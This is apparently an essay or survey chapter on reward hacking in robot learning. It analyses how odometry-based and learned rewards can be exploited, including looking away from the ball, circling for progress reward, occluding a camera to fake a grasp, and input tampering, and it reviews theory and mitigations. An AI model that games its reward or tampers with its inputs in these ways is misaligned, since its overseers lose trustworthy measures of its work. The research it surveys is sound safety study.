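An accurate position estimate matters more for this reward than for one based on the change in distance. At each step the robot receives 1 − e^(γd), where d is the estimated distance to the target and γ is a positive constant that sets how steeply the penalty grows (not the discount factor). The reward is zero at the target and increasingly negative farther away. Because each penalty depends on the distance itself, the estimates from the middle of a run don't cancel when the rewards are added up. An estimate that is 20 cm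 too close to the target reduces the penalty at every step until the filter corrects it.

Botteghi and colleagues did not train a robot on raw odometry for comparison, so we can't tell from their results how much the filter helped. Their main finding was that penalizing the robot for being near obstacles on its map raised the success rate from 68 to 93 percent. The formula multiplies this penalty by the software's confidence in the map, so in principle the robot could reduce the penalty by keeping the map uncertain. But the robot used a single map throughout training, and confidence in that map probably rose whatever the robot did.

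### A soccer robot that judges its own goals

Gao and colleagues trained a small humanoid robot, NAO, to dribble a ball on a 7 by 4.8 m half-field. They used no overhead camera or motion capture and relied almost entirely on the robot's own estimates. The policy chose the forward, sideways and turning speeds, and existing software controlled the legs. One Kalman filter estimated the robot's position from odometry and landmarks, and another tracked the ball.

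The ball often leaves the camera's view as the robot approaches or touches it. The ball's estimated position then becomes unreliable and may jump when the ball reappears. A simple distance-to-goal reward would count a jump toward the goal as progress.

The robot earns reward for getting closer to the ball, moving the ball closer to the goal and facing the ball. It earns these rewards only while the camera tracks the ball without a break. Steps in which the ball disappears or reappears don't count, so a jump in the estimate earns nothing. On its own, this rule would let the robot earn extra reward by pushing the ball toward the goal in view, looking away while the ball rolled back, and then pushing it forward again.

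A penalty for losing sight of the ball discourages this trick. The penalty grows with the time since the last sighting and reaches 0.5 per step after half a second. Twenty steps at that rate cancel the 10-point bonus for a goal. The attempt also ends if the ball stays out of view for too long.

This penalty may also discourage the robot from approaching the ball, because it tends to lose sight of the ball as it approaches. A robot that stands still and watches the ball is penalized only 0.001 per step, so 500 steps of watching add up to one step at the full penalty. In simulation, a learner without memory touched the ball in only 35 percent of attempts and ran out of time in 47 percent. It may have learned to keep its distance, or it may have been bad at following the ball, which it lost for ten seconds in 41 percent of attempts.

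Gao and colleagues also clip the rewards for approaching and facing the ball, capping how much one step can add or subtract, but they don't mention a cap on the reward for moving the ball toward the goal. Clipping limits what the robot can gain from a single bad reading, but it can also leave the robot with reward for false progress. Suppose the cap is 10 cm of progress per step. If the estimated distance to the ball shrinks by 10 cm in each of five steps and then jumps back 50 cm in one, the robot gains 50 cm worth of reward and loses only 10 cm worth.

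Another rule avoids penalising a good kick: when the ball moves toward the goal, the robot doesn't lose reward for being farther from the ball. But it can then earn the approach reward again by walking after the ball. If both rewards are one point per metre, the robot earns 1 point by kicking the ball 1 m forward and another by following it. It loses 1 point by dribbling the ball back 1 m, so each cycle gains it 1 point, minus small penalties for movement and time. The robot would gain this reward even with perfect measurements. Gao and colleagues report no such behaviour, and a robot with that much control over the ball would probably earn more by scoring.

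### Counting real goals

Counting physical goals separately kept false goals out of the physical results, but the robot could still earn the 10-point bonus for them during training. The paper doesn't report how many false goals there were.

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) calls for independent outcome checks like this one when a pretrained model supplies the reward, because a reward that is accurate on existing data may become unreliable when training leads the policy into new situations or the policy finds a shortcut. The same reasoning applies to a ball tracker.

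The team compared four learners on the real robot, each with 50 expert demonstrations and 7,000 steps. In the validation test, the robot had 16 minutes to score from five ball positions, two of which were new. A goal within four minutes counted as a success.

| Learner | Goals in training | First goal | Validation success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the ball's movement when it is out of view | 9 | 10 minutes | 100% |
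| General-purpose memory | 4 | 20 minutes | 80% |
| No memory, current estimates only | 0 | None | 0% |
| Imitates the demonstrations, no rewards | 0 | None | 0% |

The validation percentages represent five, four, zero and zero successes out of five. The learner without memory succeeded once, presumably after more than four minutes. The nine training goals also took longer than four minutes. The best learner took 62 minutes to complete its 7,000 steps, while the one with general-purpose memory finished in about 40. At that point, the best learner had five successes and the other had four. With so few goals, the physical tests show that memory helped but not which kind is better.

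Simulation provided more evidence that predicting the ball's movement helps. Over five runs per learner, average success after the first 20,000 steps was 79 percent with prediction, 64 percent with general-purpose memory and 1 percent with no memory. After 100,000 steps, the first two learners had similar success rates. However, the simulated tests used the estimated ball position to decide whether the robot had scored. They lacked the independent check that the team used on the real field, although a simulator can provide the ball's exact position.

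The three learners that used rewards all had the same reward formula, so the differences between them don't show whether its safeguards worked. Gao and colleagues did not test the safeguards by removing them. They could retrain the robot without one safeguard at a time and compare how many goal bonuses it received with how many times it physically reached the goal. If the bonuses rose and the physical arrivals did not, the missing safeguard had been preventing an exploit.

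### Rewarding an accurate position estimate

A designer can also reward the robot for keeping its position estimate accurate. *AWARE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with a drone that estimates its motion from inertial sensors and a laser scanner with a narrow view. A human pilot decides where the drone goes, and software decides which way it faces. Corners and columns help the scanner fix the drone's position, but a bare tunnel wall helps little. The learner steers indirectly, by adjusting five weights in the flight controller, such as those for getting a good view and for staying on the pilot's path.

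To compute the accuracy reward, the software takes a short stretch of the estimated path and shifts and turns it to fit the actual path as closely as possible. The remaining error is E, and the reward is

accuracy reward = e^(−300E)

The drone also earns reward for seeing new space and for turning smoothly. *AEOS* (2025) describes an earlier system with a motorised scanner, where the reward similarly combines seeing new space with keeping odometry error low.

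Computing this accuracy reward requires the drone's actual path, which the simulator provided during training. The reward therefore can't replace missing ground truth, and a designer who has that path could also reward actual progress toward a goal. The accuracy reward is meant to teach the drone habits that keep its position estimate accurate later, when it no longer has the exact position. In four real-world tests, the drone flew without further training. The team still needed ground truth to measure the drone's errors, so they scanned each site beforehand with a surveying instrument.

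Across eight simulated sites, the average position error was 3.41 m, compared with 4.72 m for the best fixed setting of the controller. A 2.3 km tunnel with few features accounts for most of both averages, and without it the errors are 1.35 m and 2.63 m. In the same tunnel, the position estimate for a drone that turned at a constant rate was off by more than 130 m, so laser-based estimates can also drift badly in places where everything looks alike.

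The accuracy reward could distort what the robot learns, partly because shifting and turning each short stretch of path removes the drift built up before it. A path that bends slowly away from the true one can therefore still earn almost full reward. In this case, the position error over the whole flight also fell, even though the reward ignored earlier drift.

The reward also falls steeply as the error E grows. If E is in metres, the reward is 0.74 for an error of 1 mm, 0.05 for 1 cm and almost zero for 5 cm. Reducing an error from 10 cm to 5 cm therefore adds almost no reward, so the learner has little incentive to improve in the hardest places. The results are consistent with this, as the error fell by only 8 and 15 percent in the two tunnels and by 18 to 59 percent elsewhere, compared with the best fixed setting for each site. But tunnels also have fewer useful features to look at, which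 alone could explain the difference.

A robot that chose its own route could earn the accuracy reward by staying where its position is easy to estimate, and it might avoid a bare corridor even if that led to the goal. The reward would discourage the robot from spinning its wheels on sand, since that makes the odometry wrong, but the robot could earn just as much by standing still. Zhang and colleagues limited this risk by letting the pilot choose the route and by restricting how far the learner could change the weights.

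### Rewarding the robot's confidence

Without ground truth, a robot can't measure the error in its position estimate, but its software can estimate how uncertain that position is. Arce Llobera and colleagues based part of their reward on this uncertainty. The robots lose reward for being uncertain and earn reward when the uncertainty falls. They also earn less for exploring while uncertainty is high, unless they are reducing it.

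In a simulated test, U followed the actual position error with a delay. The correlation was 0.77 after the team shifted the curves to align them. They say the robot first gets lost and only then becomes uncertain. During the delay, it can collect the full exploration reward while its position estimate gets worse.

The reward for a change in uncertainty can also pay for going in circles, much as the bicycle's reward did. Apart from a constant factor, it is

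e^(old U) × (old U − new U)

If U rises from 0 to 1 in one step, the robot loses 1 point. If U then falls back to 0 in one step, the robot earns 2.72, for a net gain of 1.72. The net gain is smaller when U changes more slowly, falling to 0.17 with ten equal steps up and ten down. The separate penalty for being uncertain may cancel the gain, depending on the weights, and the team does not report any robot getting lost on purpose.

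The team left out penalties for driving slowly or in circles because such penalties can conflict with other parts of the reward and lead to reward hacking. They reduced the positive rewards near obstacles to stop the robots from staying close to the walls. In one of the test buildings, robots with the full reward collided in 11 percent of runs, compared with 24 percent for robots that neither observed their uncertainty nor had it in their reward. The robots with the full reward also visited fewer squares, 416 compared with 482. The full reward included the reduction near obstacles, which may account for some or all of the difference in collisions.

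## What the general theory of proxy rewards says about these cases

The rover, the bicycle and the learning robots went wrong, or could have gone wrong, at different points between the measurement and the goal. The table compares these cases.

| Case | Rewarded quantity | Departure from arrival | Could the learner increase the measurement error? | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity at Purgatory | None (the wheel count ended the drive) | Wheels dug while the rover stood still | No learner | Slip checks by camera |
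| Simulated bicycle | Approach to the goal, with no penalty for retreat | Circled near the start | No, position was exact | Penalty for retreat, or potential-based shaping |
| Khepera | Wheel speed, straightness, distance from walls | No destination in the formula | Perhaps, against an obstacle its sensors miss; not observed | None needed in a looped corridor |
| Lego line follower | Staying on the line | Shuttled along a straight | No, the sensor was right | None reported |
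| Racing robot | Squared throttle | Zigzagged on the real robot | No, but it exploited the simulated physics | Penalty for extreme steering jumps |
| Diving A1 robot | Speed along its nose | Fell forward | No, the speed was real | Speed along the ground |
| HoneyBadger | Speed estimated from its legs | No destination, and a low reading | Partly, since jittery motion made it worse | Smoothed commands |
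| Habitat robots of 2019 | Approach and a short path | Slid along walls | Yes, in the recorded path length | Simulator stops the robot on contact |
| Mapping robots | New area on the map | Drift can draw a wall twice | Perhaps, through blocked moves; not reported | Reward only for squares that match the building |
| Soccer robot | Estimated progress of the ball | The estimate can jump toward the goal | Perhaps, by looking away; not tested | No progress reward while the ball is out of view |

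Only the sliding robots are known to have increased a measurement error through training, and that error was in a simulator's record of their path, not in odometry. The bicycle, the line follower and the diving robot would have earned the same rewards with perfect sensors. Opportunity, which wasn't learning, is the only case where a better sensor was the main fix.

### Proxies that can never do harm

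Designers want to know before training whether a proxy is safe. Skalse, Howe and colleagues define safety strictly in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if some change of policy raises the average return under one and lowers it under the other. Otherwise they are unhackable, and raising the proxy return can never lower the true return.

One example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because no set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on it than cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more.

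In the sand example, suppose the robot can also stay where it is, and gets a bonus of 5 when a beacon at the goal detects it. The true returns, which exclude the bonus, are 8.8 for the detour, 0 for the sand and 0 for staying put. The proxy returns are 13.8, 9.0 and 0. The proxy doesn't reverse the true order of any two options, so it looks safe.

The robot could also toss a coin, taking the detour on heads and staying put on tails. Its average true return would be 4.4 and its average proxy return 6.9. Adding this one policy makes the proxy hackable, because switching from the coin to the sand raises the proxy return to 9.0 and lowers the true return to 0.

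Nearly every proxy can be hacked in the same way. A policy's average return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so the robot can get any return between those of a good policy and a bad one by mixing the two. Unless the two rewards agree exactly, some mixture will rank above another policy on one reward and below it on the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all random policies are allowed, the rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy does not avoid the problem. Useful unhackable proxies do exist when the robot can choose only from a finite list of policies.

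Potential-based shaping meets the strict condition if it subtracts the robot's progress reward at the end of the run, because it then leaves the task's ranking of policies unchanged.

A hackable proxy may not cause harm. With the beacon bonus, the best policy is still the detour, and a robot that trains for long enough should find it. But a half-trained robot that reaches the goal on half its runs could discover the sand first and get worse. The definition of an unhackable proxy rules out even such a temporary loss, which is why so few proxies satisfy it.

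### Why the true return can rise and then fall

Karwowski and colleagues use geometry to explain how a proxy can help at first and do harm later. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are the discounted frequencies with which the policy takes each action in each state. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and training on it moves the policy as far in that direction as it can go within the solid.

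If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, moving along the proxy direction raises both returns at first. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn and follow the face. The new direction still raises the proxy return, but it may lower the true return.

With three options, the solid is a triangle. In the sand example without a bonus, the proxy returns are 8.8 for the detour, 9.0 for the sand and 0 for staying put. If the robot starts by picking each option a third of the time, the fastest way to raise the proxy return is to stay put less often and take both routes more often. By the time the robot never stays put, it takes the detour on 49 percent of runs and the sand on 51 percent. After that, it can raise the proxy return only by taking the sand more often and the detour less often.

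| Stage of training | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Each option a third of the time | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| Never stays put | 8.9 | 4.4 |
| Always takes the sand | 9.0 | 0 |

The robot loses all of its true return in gaining the last 0.1 of proxy return. The angle between the two rewards in this case is about 61 degrees.

To find out how common such drops are, Karwowski and colleagues trained policies in small simulated worlds, including grids, a walk beside a cliff and randomly generated networks of states. They drew pairs of reward functions at random and blended them to get proxies at a range of angles to the true reward. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, the true return rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder. That figure depends on how they drew the rewards, so it isn't an estimate of how often odometry rewards fail.

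The proposed remedy is to stop training early. The designer supplies an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when the gain in proxy return per unit of change in the policy falls below sin θ times the maximum possible. With a limit of 30 degrees, for example, training stops when the gain falls below half the maximum.

In the sand example, the rate drops to 2 percent of the maximum once the robot no longer stays put. Any limit above about 1.1 degrees therefore halts training at that point, before the true return falls. But the robot then gets stuck in the sand on half its runs, and its true return of 4.4 is half what the detour would earn. In the published experiments, the rule likewise prevented every drop in true return but lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the kind of world.

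One objection is that this account makes Goodhart's law a problem of approximation, when the serious failures come from proxies that stop working altogether in some conditions. If the proxy return is always within a small amount ε of the true return, the policy with the highest proxy return is at most 2ε worse than the best policy. A robot whose odometry is never off by more than 10 cm can therefore lose at most 20 cm of progress by maximizing measured progress.

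That reassuring description fits slip on ordinary floors but not slip on loose sand, as at Purgatory. The geometry can handle an error as large as the one in the sand example, because 61 degrees is a wide angle.

The objection matters more for how a designer would find the angle. Someone who had tested the robot only on firm floors would see the wheel count match the tape measure and might set θ to zero. Training would then continue until the robot learned to go to the sand. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may give no protection in the worst case if θ is set too low. To choose θ safely, the designer must already know that the wheels slip on some ground.

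### Learning the true reward from corrupt readings

A learner might do better by treating its reward readings as evidence about the true reward, but only if it makes some assumption about where the readings can be wrong. In the paper that describes the robot in the shower, Everitt and colleagues prove that without such an assumption, for any learner there is a world in which it loses at least half as much true reward as the worst possible learner could lose.

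The proof pairs every world with another in which the good and bad places are swapped but the corrupted reward looks the same. A robot can face a similar pair of floors. On the first, the sand slips and the detour is firm. On the second, the sand is packed hard and the detour is covered in ice. If the wheels turn equally far on both floors, a robot that learns only from its wheel counts has to behave identically on them. If it always takes the detour, it reaches the goal on the first floor but gets stuck on the second.

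Everitt and colleagues showed that a learner that aims for the true reward can do as badly as one that simply maximises its readings, even in worlds where at most a few places give corrupt readings, high rewards are common and the learner can never get trapped. With ten places that might be corrupt, either learner can lose an average of 0.9 per step, out of a maximum of 1.

Outside information can let the learner work out all the true rewards in a finite time. This happens if the designers make certain places safe, meaning that readings taken there are always right, and if the reward of every other place can be observed from a safe one. The paper's example of a safe place is a laboratory where the designers have made virtually certain that no reading is corrupt. For a robot scored on odometry, measuring its final position with a tape serves a similar purpose, since the measurement is right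 wherever the robot stopped.

The paper also suggests choosing at random among the options with high readings, a method called quantilisation. This helps when good options far outnumber corrupt ones. If 95 firm routes and 5 sandy ones all score above 8, a robot that picks one of them at random gets stuck 5 percent of the time, while a robot that picks the highest-scoring route gets stuck every time if a sandy route scores slightly more than the firm ones. The method helps little on a beach, where most of the short routes are sandy.

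### Rewarding what the robot believes

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) examines errors that an agent has a reason to cause. A capable agent might rewrite the program that computes its reward, or it might leave the program alone and influence the information the program receives about the world, which the paper calls input tampering. Spinning the wheels on sand fits this second description because the program correctly computes a reward from a false position, whereas the program in the circling bicycle case had the bicycle's true position. Skalse and colleagues consider the boundary between tampering and other reward hacking somewhat imprecise.

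An agent has a reason to cause an event if it can cause it and the event raises its reward. Everitt and colleagues check for this by drawing a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. For a robot rewarded on wheel distance, the arrows run from the throttle to slip, then to the wheel count, then to the reward. If the reward comes only from a beacon, no arrow leads from the wheel count to the reward, and the robot gains nothing by inflating the count. If the odometry noise is purely random, no arrow leads from the throttle to the noise. An incentive to cause an event requires a path from the robot's action through the event to the reward, but such a path doesn't guarantee that the incentive exists.

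Designers can have an agent judge all its plans by its current reward program, so that it gains nothing by rewriting that program. This does not prevent wheel spin, which leaves the program unchanged. The proposed remedy for input tampering is to reward the agent for what it believes about the state of the world instead of what its sensors show. A robot that holds a photograph of the charging dock in front of its camera sees a dock, but if it knows about the photograph, it does not believe it has arrived.

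The remedy fails if the belief is itself built from odometry. If a robot has only wheel encoders, its belief about its position comes entirely from the wheel count, so on the sand that belief still shows 10 m covered and the robot earns 9.0 as before. The walking robots and the soccer robot were already trained with rewards based on a belief about the state, which they computed with a Kalman filter.

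Suppose instead that the robot assigns probability q to its wheels slipping in the sand, which would leave it with 1 m of progress instead of 10. Its expected progress across the sand is then 10 − 9q, and after the wheel penalty the sand is worth 9 − 9q. The detour is worth 8.8, so it is the better choice whenever q is above about 2.2 percent.

The robot has to suspect the sand in particular. If it assigns the same probability of slipping to both routes, with the same loss of progress, both values fall by 9q and the sand route's value stays 0.2 higher. The robot can't work out from its wheel counts which surface to distrust. It needs a camera, a beacon, or a designer who writes that information into its model of the world.

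If a robot with a camera learns by trial and error, training would also favour looking away from the ground. A robot that starts with a 1 percent suspicion of the sand and never looks down earns 8.91 on the sand, more than on the detour. If it watches the ground and notices that it isn't moving, the reward drops to about 0. The soccer robot's penalty for losing sight of the ball discourages this kind of behaviour.

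### Accurate on firm ground

A wheel count is usually a good measure of progress in the conditions where people have tested it. Laidlaw and colleagues base a definition of reward hacking on this kind of agreement between a proxy and the true reward, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) starts from their definition. The proxy must be positively correlated with the true reward over the states and actions that occur under a reference policy, such as that of a careful driver who stays on firm ground. Elsewhere, the two can differ by any amount. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

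The sand case fits the theory well. On the driver's routes, wheel distance and real progress are correlated, but the trained robot leaves those routes for the sand, the one place where they aren't. Its true return is 0, compared with the driver's 8.8.

The bicycle fits the theory less well. If it rides equally often in every direction, the reward for approaching the goal has a correlation of about 0.92 with actual progress, where retreat counts as negative progress. Yet a bicycle riding in circles could still gain reward on every lap. This circling is hacking if the reference policy is a rider who reaches the goal, because that rider does better. It may not be hacking if the reference policy is a bicycle that has only just learned to balance, since that bicycle gets nowhere either.

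Laidlaw and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty that grows as the trained policy's behaviour departs from the reference policy's. They measure the departure as the square root of the chi-squared divergence. Suppose the careful driver spends 2 percent of the time on sand. The departure is then 0.14 for a robot that spends 4 percent of its time there and 7 for one that is always there. If the driver never touches sand, any time the robot spends on it makes the departure infinite. Full throttle would also count as a departure from a gentle driver, so the penalty covers wheel spin on a firm floor too.

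The designer multiplies the departure by √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation, and by the spread of the proxy reward. The square-root factor is 0.87 at a correlation of 0.5 but 0.14 at 0.99, and at exactly 1 the penalty disappears. So the more accurate the wheel count is on firm ground, the less the penalty discourages the robot from leaving firm ground. If the driver never visits sand, the departure is infinite, which in theory makes up for this, but a neural network has to estimate the departure and can get it wrong. Liu, Sun and Zheng found that the original version gave this network too little training, and that its policies still went to places the reference policy never visited.

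### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Liu and colleagues propose training a policy to maximise its return under the least favourable reward function that has the required correlation with the proxy. They tested this method on simulated traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-sugar control, a tomato-watering grid world, and language model training. It achieved better worst-case returns than the earlier penalty.

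The traffic test is the closest to odometry. Its proxy included vehicle speed where the true reward included commuting time, much as a robot might be rewarded for speed when the designer wants it to arrive. The speed readings in this test were correct, though. The method also needs a value for r, which the team chose by trying several and keeping the one with the best worst-case return. A wheel count that is nearly perfect on firm ground would weaken this method's penalty as well, because the penalty contains the same factor √(1 − r²).

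*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) describes a method that reduces the estimated value of actions whose rewards seem unreliable. Several copies of the learner estimate the value of each action, and several annotators rate its reward. The method divides the estimated value by a number that grows with disagreement among the copies or among the annotators. The tests used grid worlds with trap squares that gave misleading rewards, as well as two simulated walking machines, and used programs in place of human annotators. In the largest comparison, visits to the traps fell by 93.6 percent.

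A robot sent to a location has to reach it as well as avoid traps. The goal square was worth 10 points, and the average reward with this method was 1.23. Singha describes the low reward as intended, since the agent gives up the reward from the traps, but this average does not show how often the agent reached the goal.

The method also assumes that large reward errors come with high uncertainty. Slip breaks this assumption because the robot gets 9.0 on the sand every time, so all the copies learn the same estimate. Rewards for trips that make real progress may vary more. If the copies' estimates for the detour had a standard deviation of 0.5 and the method divided the detour's value by 1 plus the standard deviation, that value would fall from 8.8 to 5.9 while the sand's stayed at 9.0, making the exploit more attractive. Human annotators watching the robot could mark the sand down, but the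 protection would then come from their observations rather than the uncertainty discount.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designer's reward and learn a correction to add to it. The procedure repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Show a person pairs of runs, one from this policy and one from a reference policy, and ask which is better.
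3. Fit a correction that makes the reward agree with the answers.
4. Add the correction to the original reward and train again.

The method is meant to leave the original reward unchanged when it already ranks a pair of runs correctly. If the ranking is wrong, the method tends to lower the reward of the worse run instead of raising that of the better one. On the sand, the person would see one robot at the goal and another stuck with its wheels turning. The odometry reward scores the stuck robot only 0.2 higher, so a small correction would reverse the order.

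Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on simulated tasks known to produce reward hacking. It matched or beat the alternatives, including learning a reward from scratch, and needed far fewer comparisons. A program that knew the true reward made these comparisons. With a physical robot, a person making them would have to see the robot's actual position, and the correction would have to depend on something that differs between sand and firm ground. If the robot records only wheel counts and commands, a metre on sand may look exactly like a metre on concrete in its data, and a correction that lowers the reward for one would lower it for both. Recording the robot's position on the floor or the current its motors draw might distinguish the two.

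### Cameras and learned judges

A camera measures movement without relying on the wheels' grip. It would have revealed the spinning wheels in every constructed example, and it did so for Opportunity. A learner may still find behaviour that looks right only from the camera's position.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells a case from 2017 in which researchers trained a simulated claw to grasp objects. People watched short video clips, all shown from a single viewpoint, and chose the one that came closer to a grasp. The reward was learned from their choices. The claw learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be holding the object when it wasn't touching it. The researchers addressed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

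A robot driving across a floor could produce the same illusion. Suppose a camera 2 m above the floor watches a goal mark 10 m away, and the robot is 30 cm tall. If the robot stops directly between the camera and the mark, 1.5 m short of the mark, its top edge covers the mark in the image. A judge that checks whether the robot overlaps the mark would count this as an arrival. A camera directly above the goal would show the gap, as would a second camera at the side. As with the odometry, the solution is a measurement that fails under different conditions, and here that only requires a better camera position.

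Designers increasingly replace the human judge with a trained model. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, studied such judges for programs that generate video of a robot carrying out a task. They found that existing judges gave high scores to four kinds of poor video. In some, blur, shadow or an object in front hid a fault. In others, the robot hardly moved, the background became simpler, or the robot appeared to follow the instruction but the video broke the laws of physics. A video with a hidden fault scored 0.79 out of 1 for visual quality.

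Their own judge first describes 32 frames without knowing the task, so that the instruction can't influence what it reports. It separately lists what the task requires, then compares the two and goes back to the frames it is unsure about, with help from software that tracks moving points. It grades the task T, the physics P and the picture V, each with a maximum of 1, and computes

reward = (0.70T + 0.20P + 0.10V) × (0.5 + 0.5P)

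By this formula alone, a clear and physically plausible video of a complete failure would earn 0.30. Another rule therefore sets the reward to zero if the evidence shows that the task failed or if an essential part of the task can't be seen. Under that rule, a grasp hidden behind the claw would earn no reward. Opportunity's software had the opposite default, keeping the wheel-based estimate whenever visual odometry failed.

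Training with this judge improved the benchmark results of three video-generating models, and in separate tests the judge gave fewer undeserved rewards to failed or hidden attempts. Li and colleagues developed it on 100 ordinary videos and 80 chosen to include exploits and controls, and they caution that its results on those videos do not establish how well it will judge new ones. A policy trained against the judge for a long time would produce videos unlike any of those 180.

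A generated video doesn't record a physical robot, so the judge can check only the images. A robot in a building can also touch a charger or pass a beacon, and a designer can use either event to check the judge's decision about whether the robot arrived.
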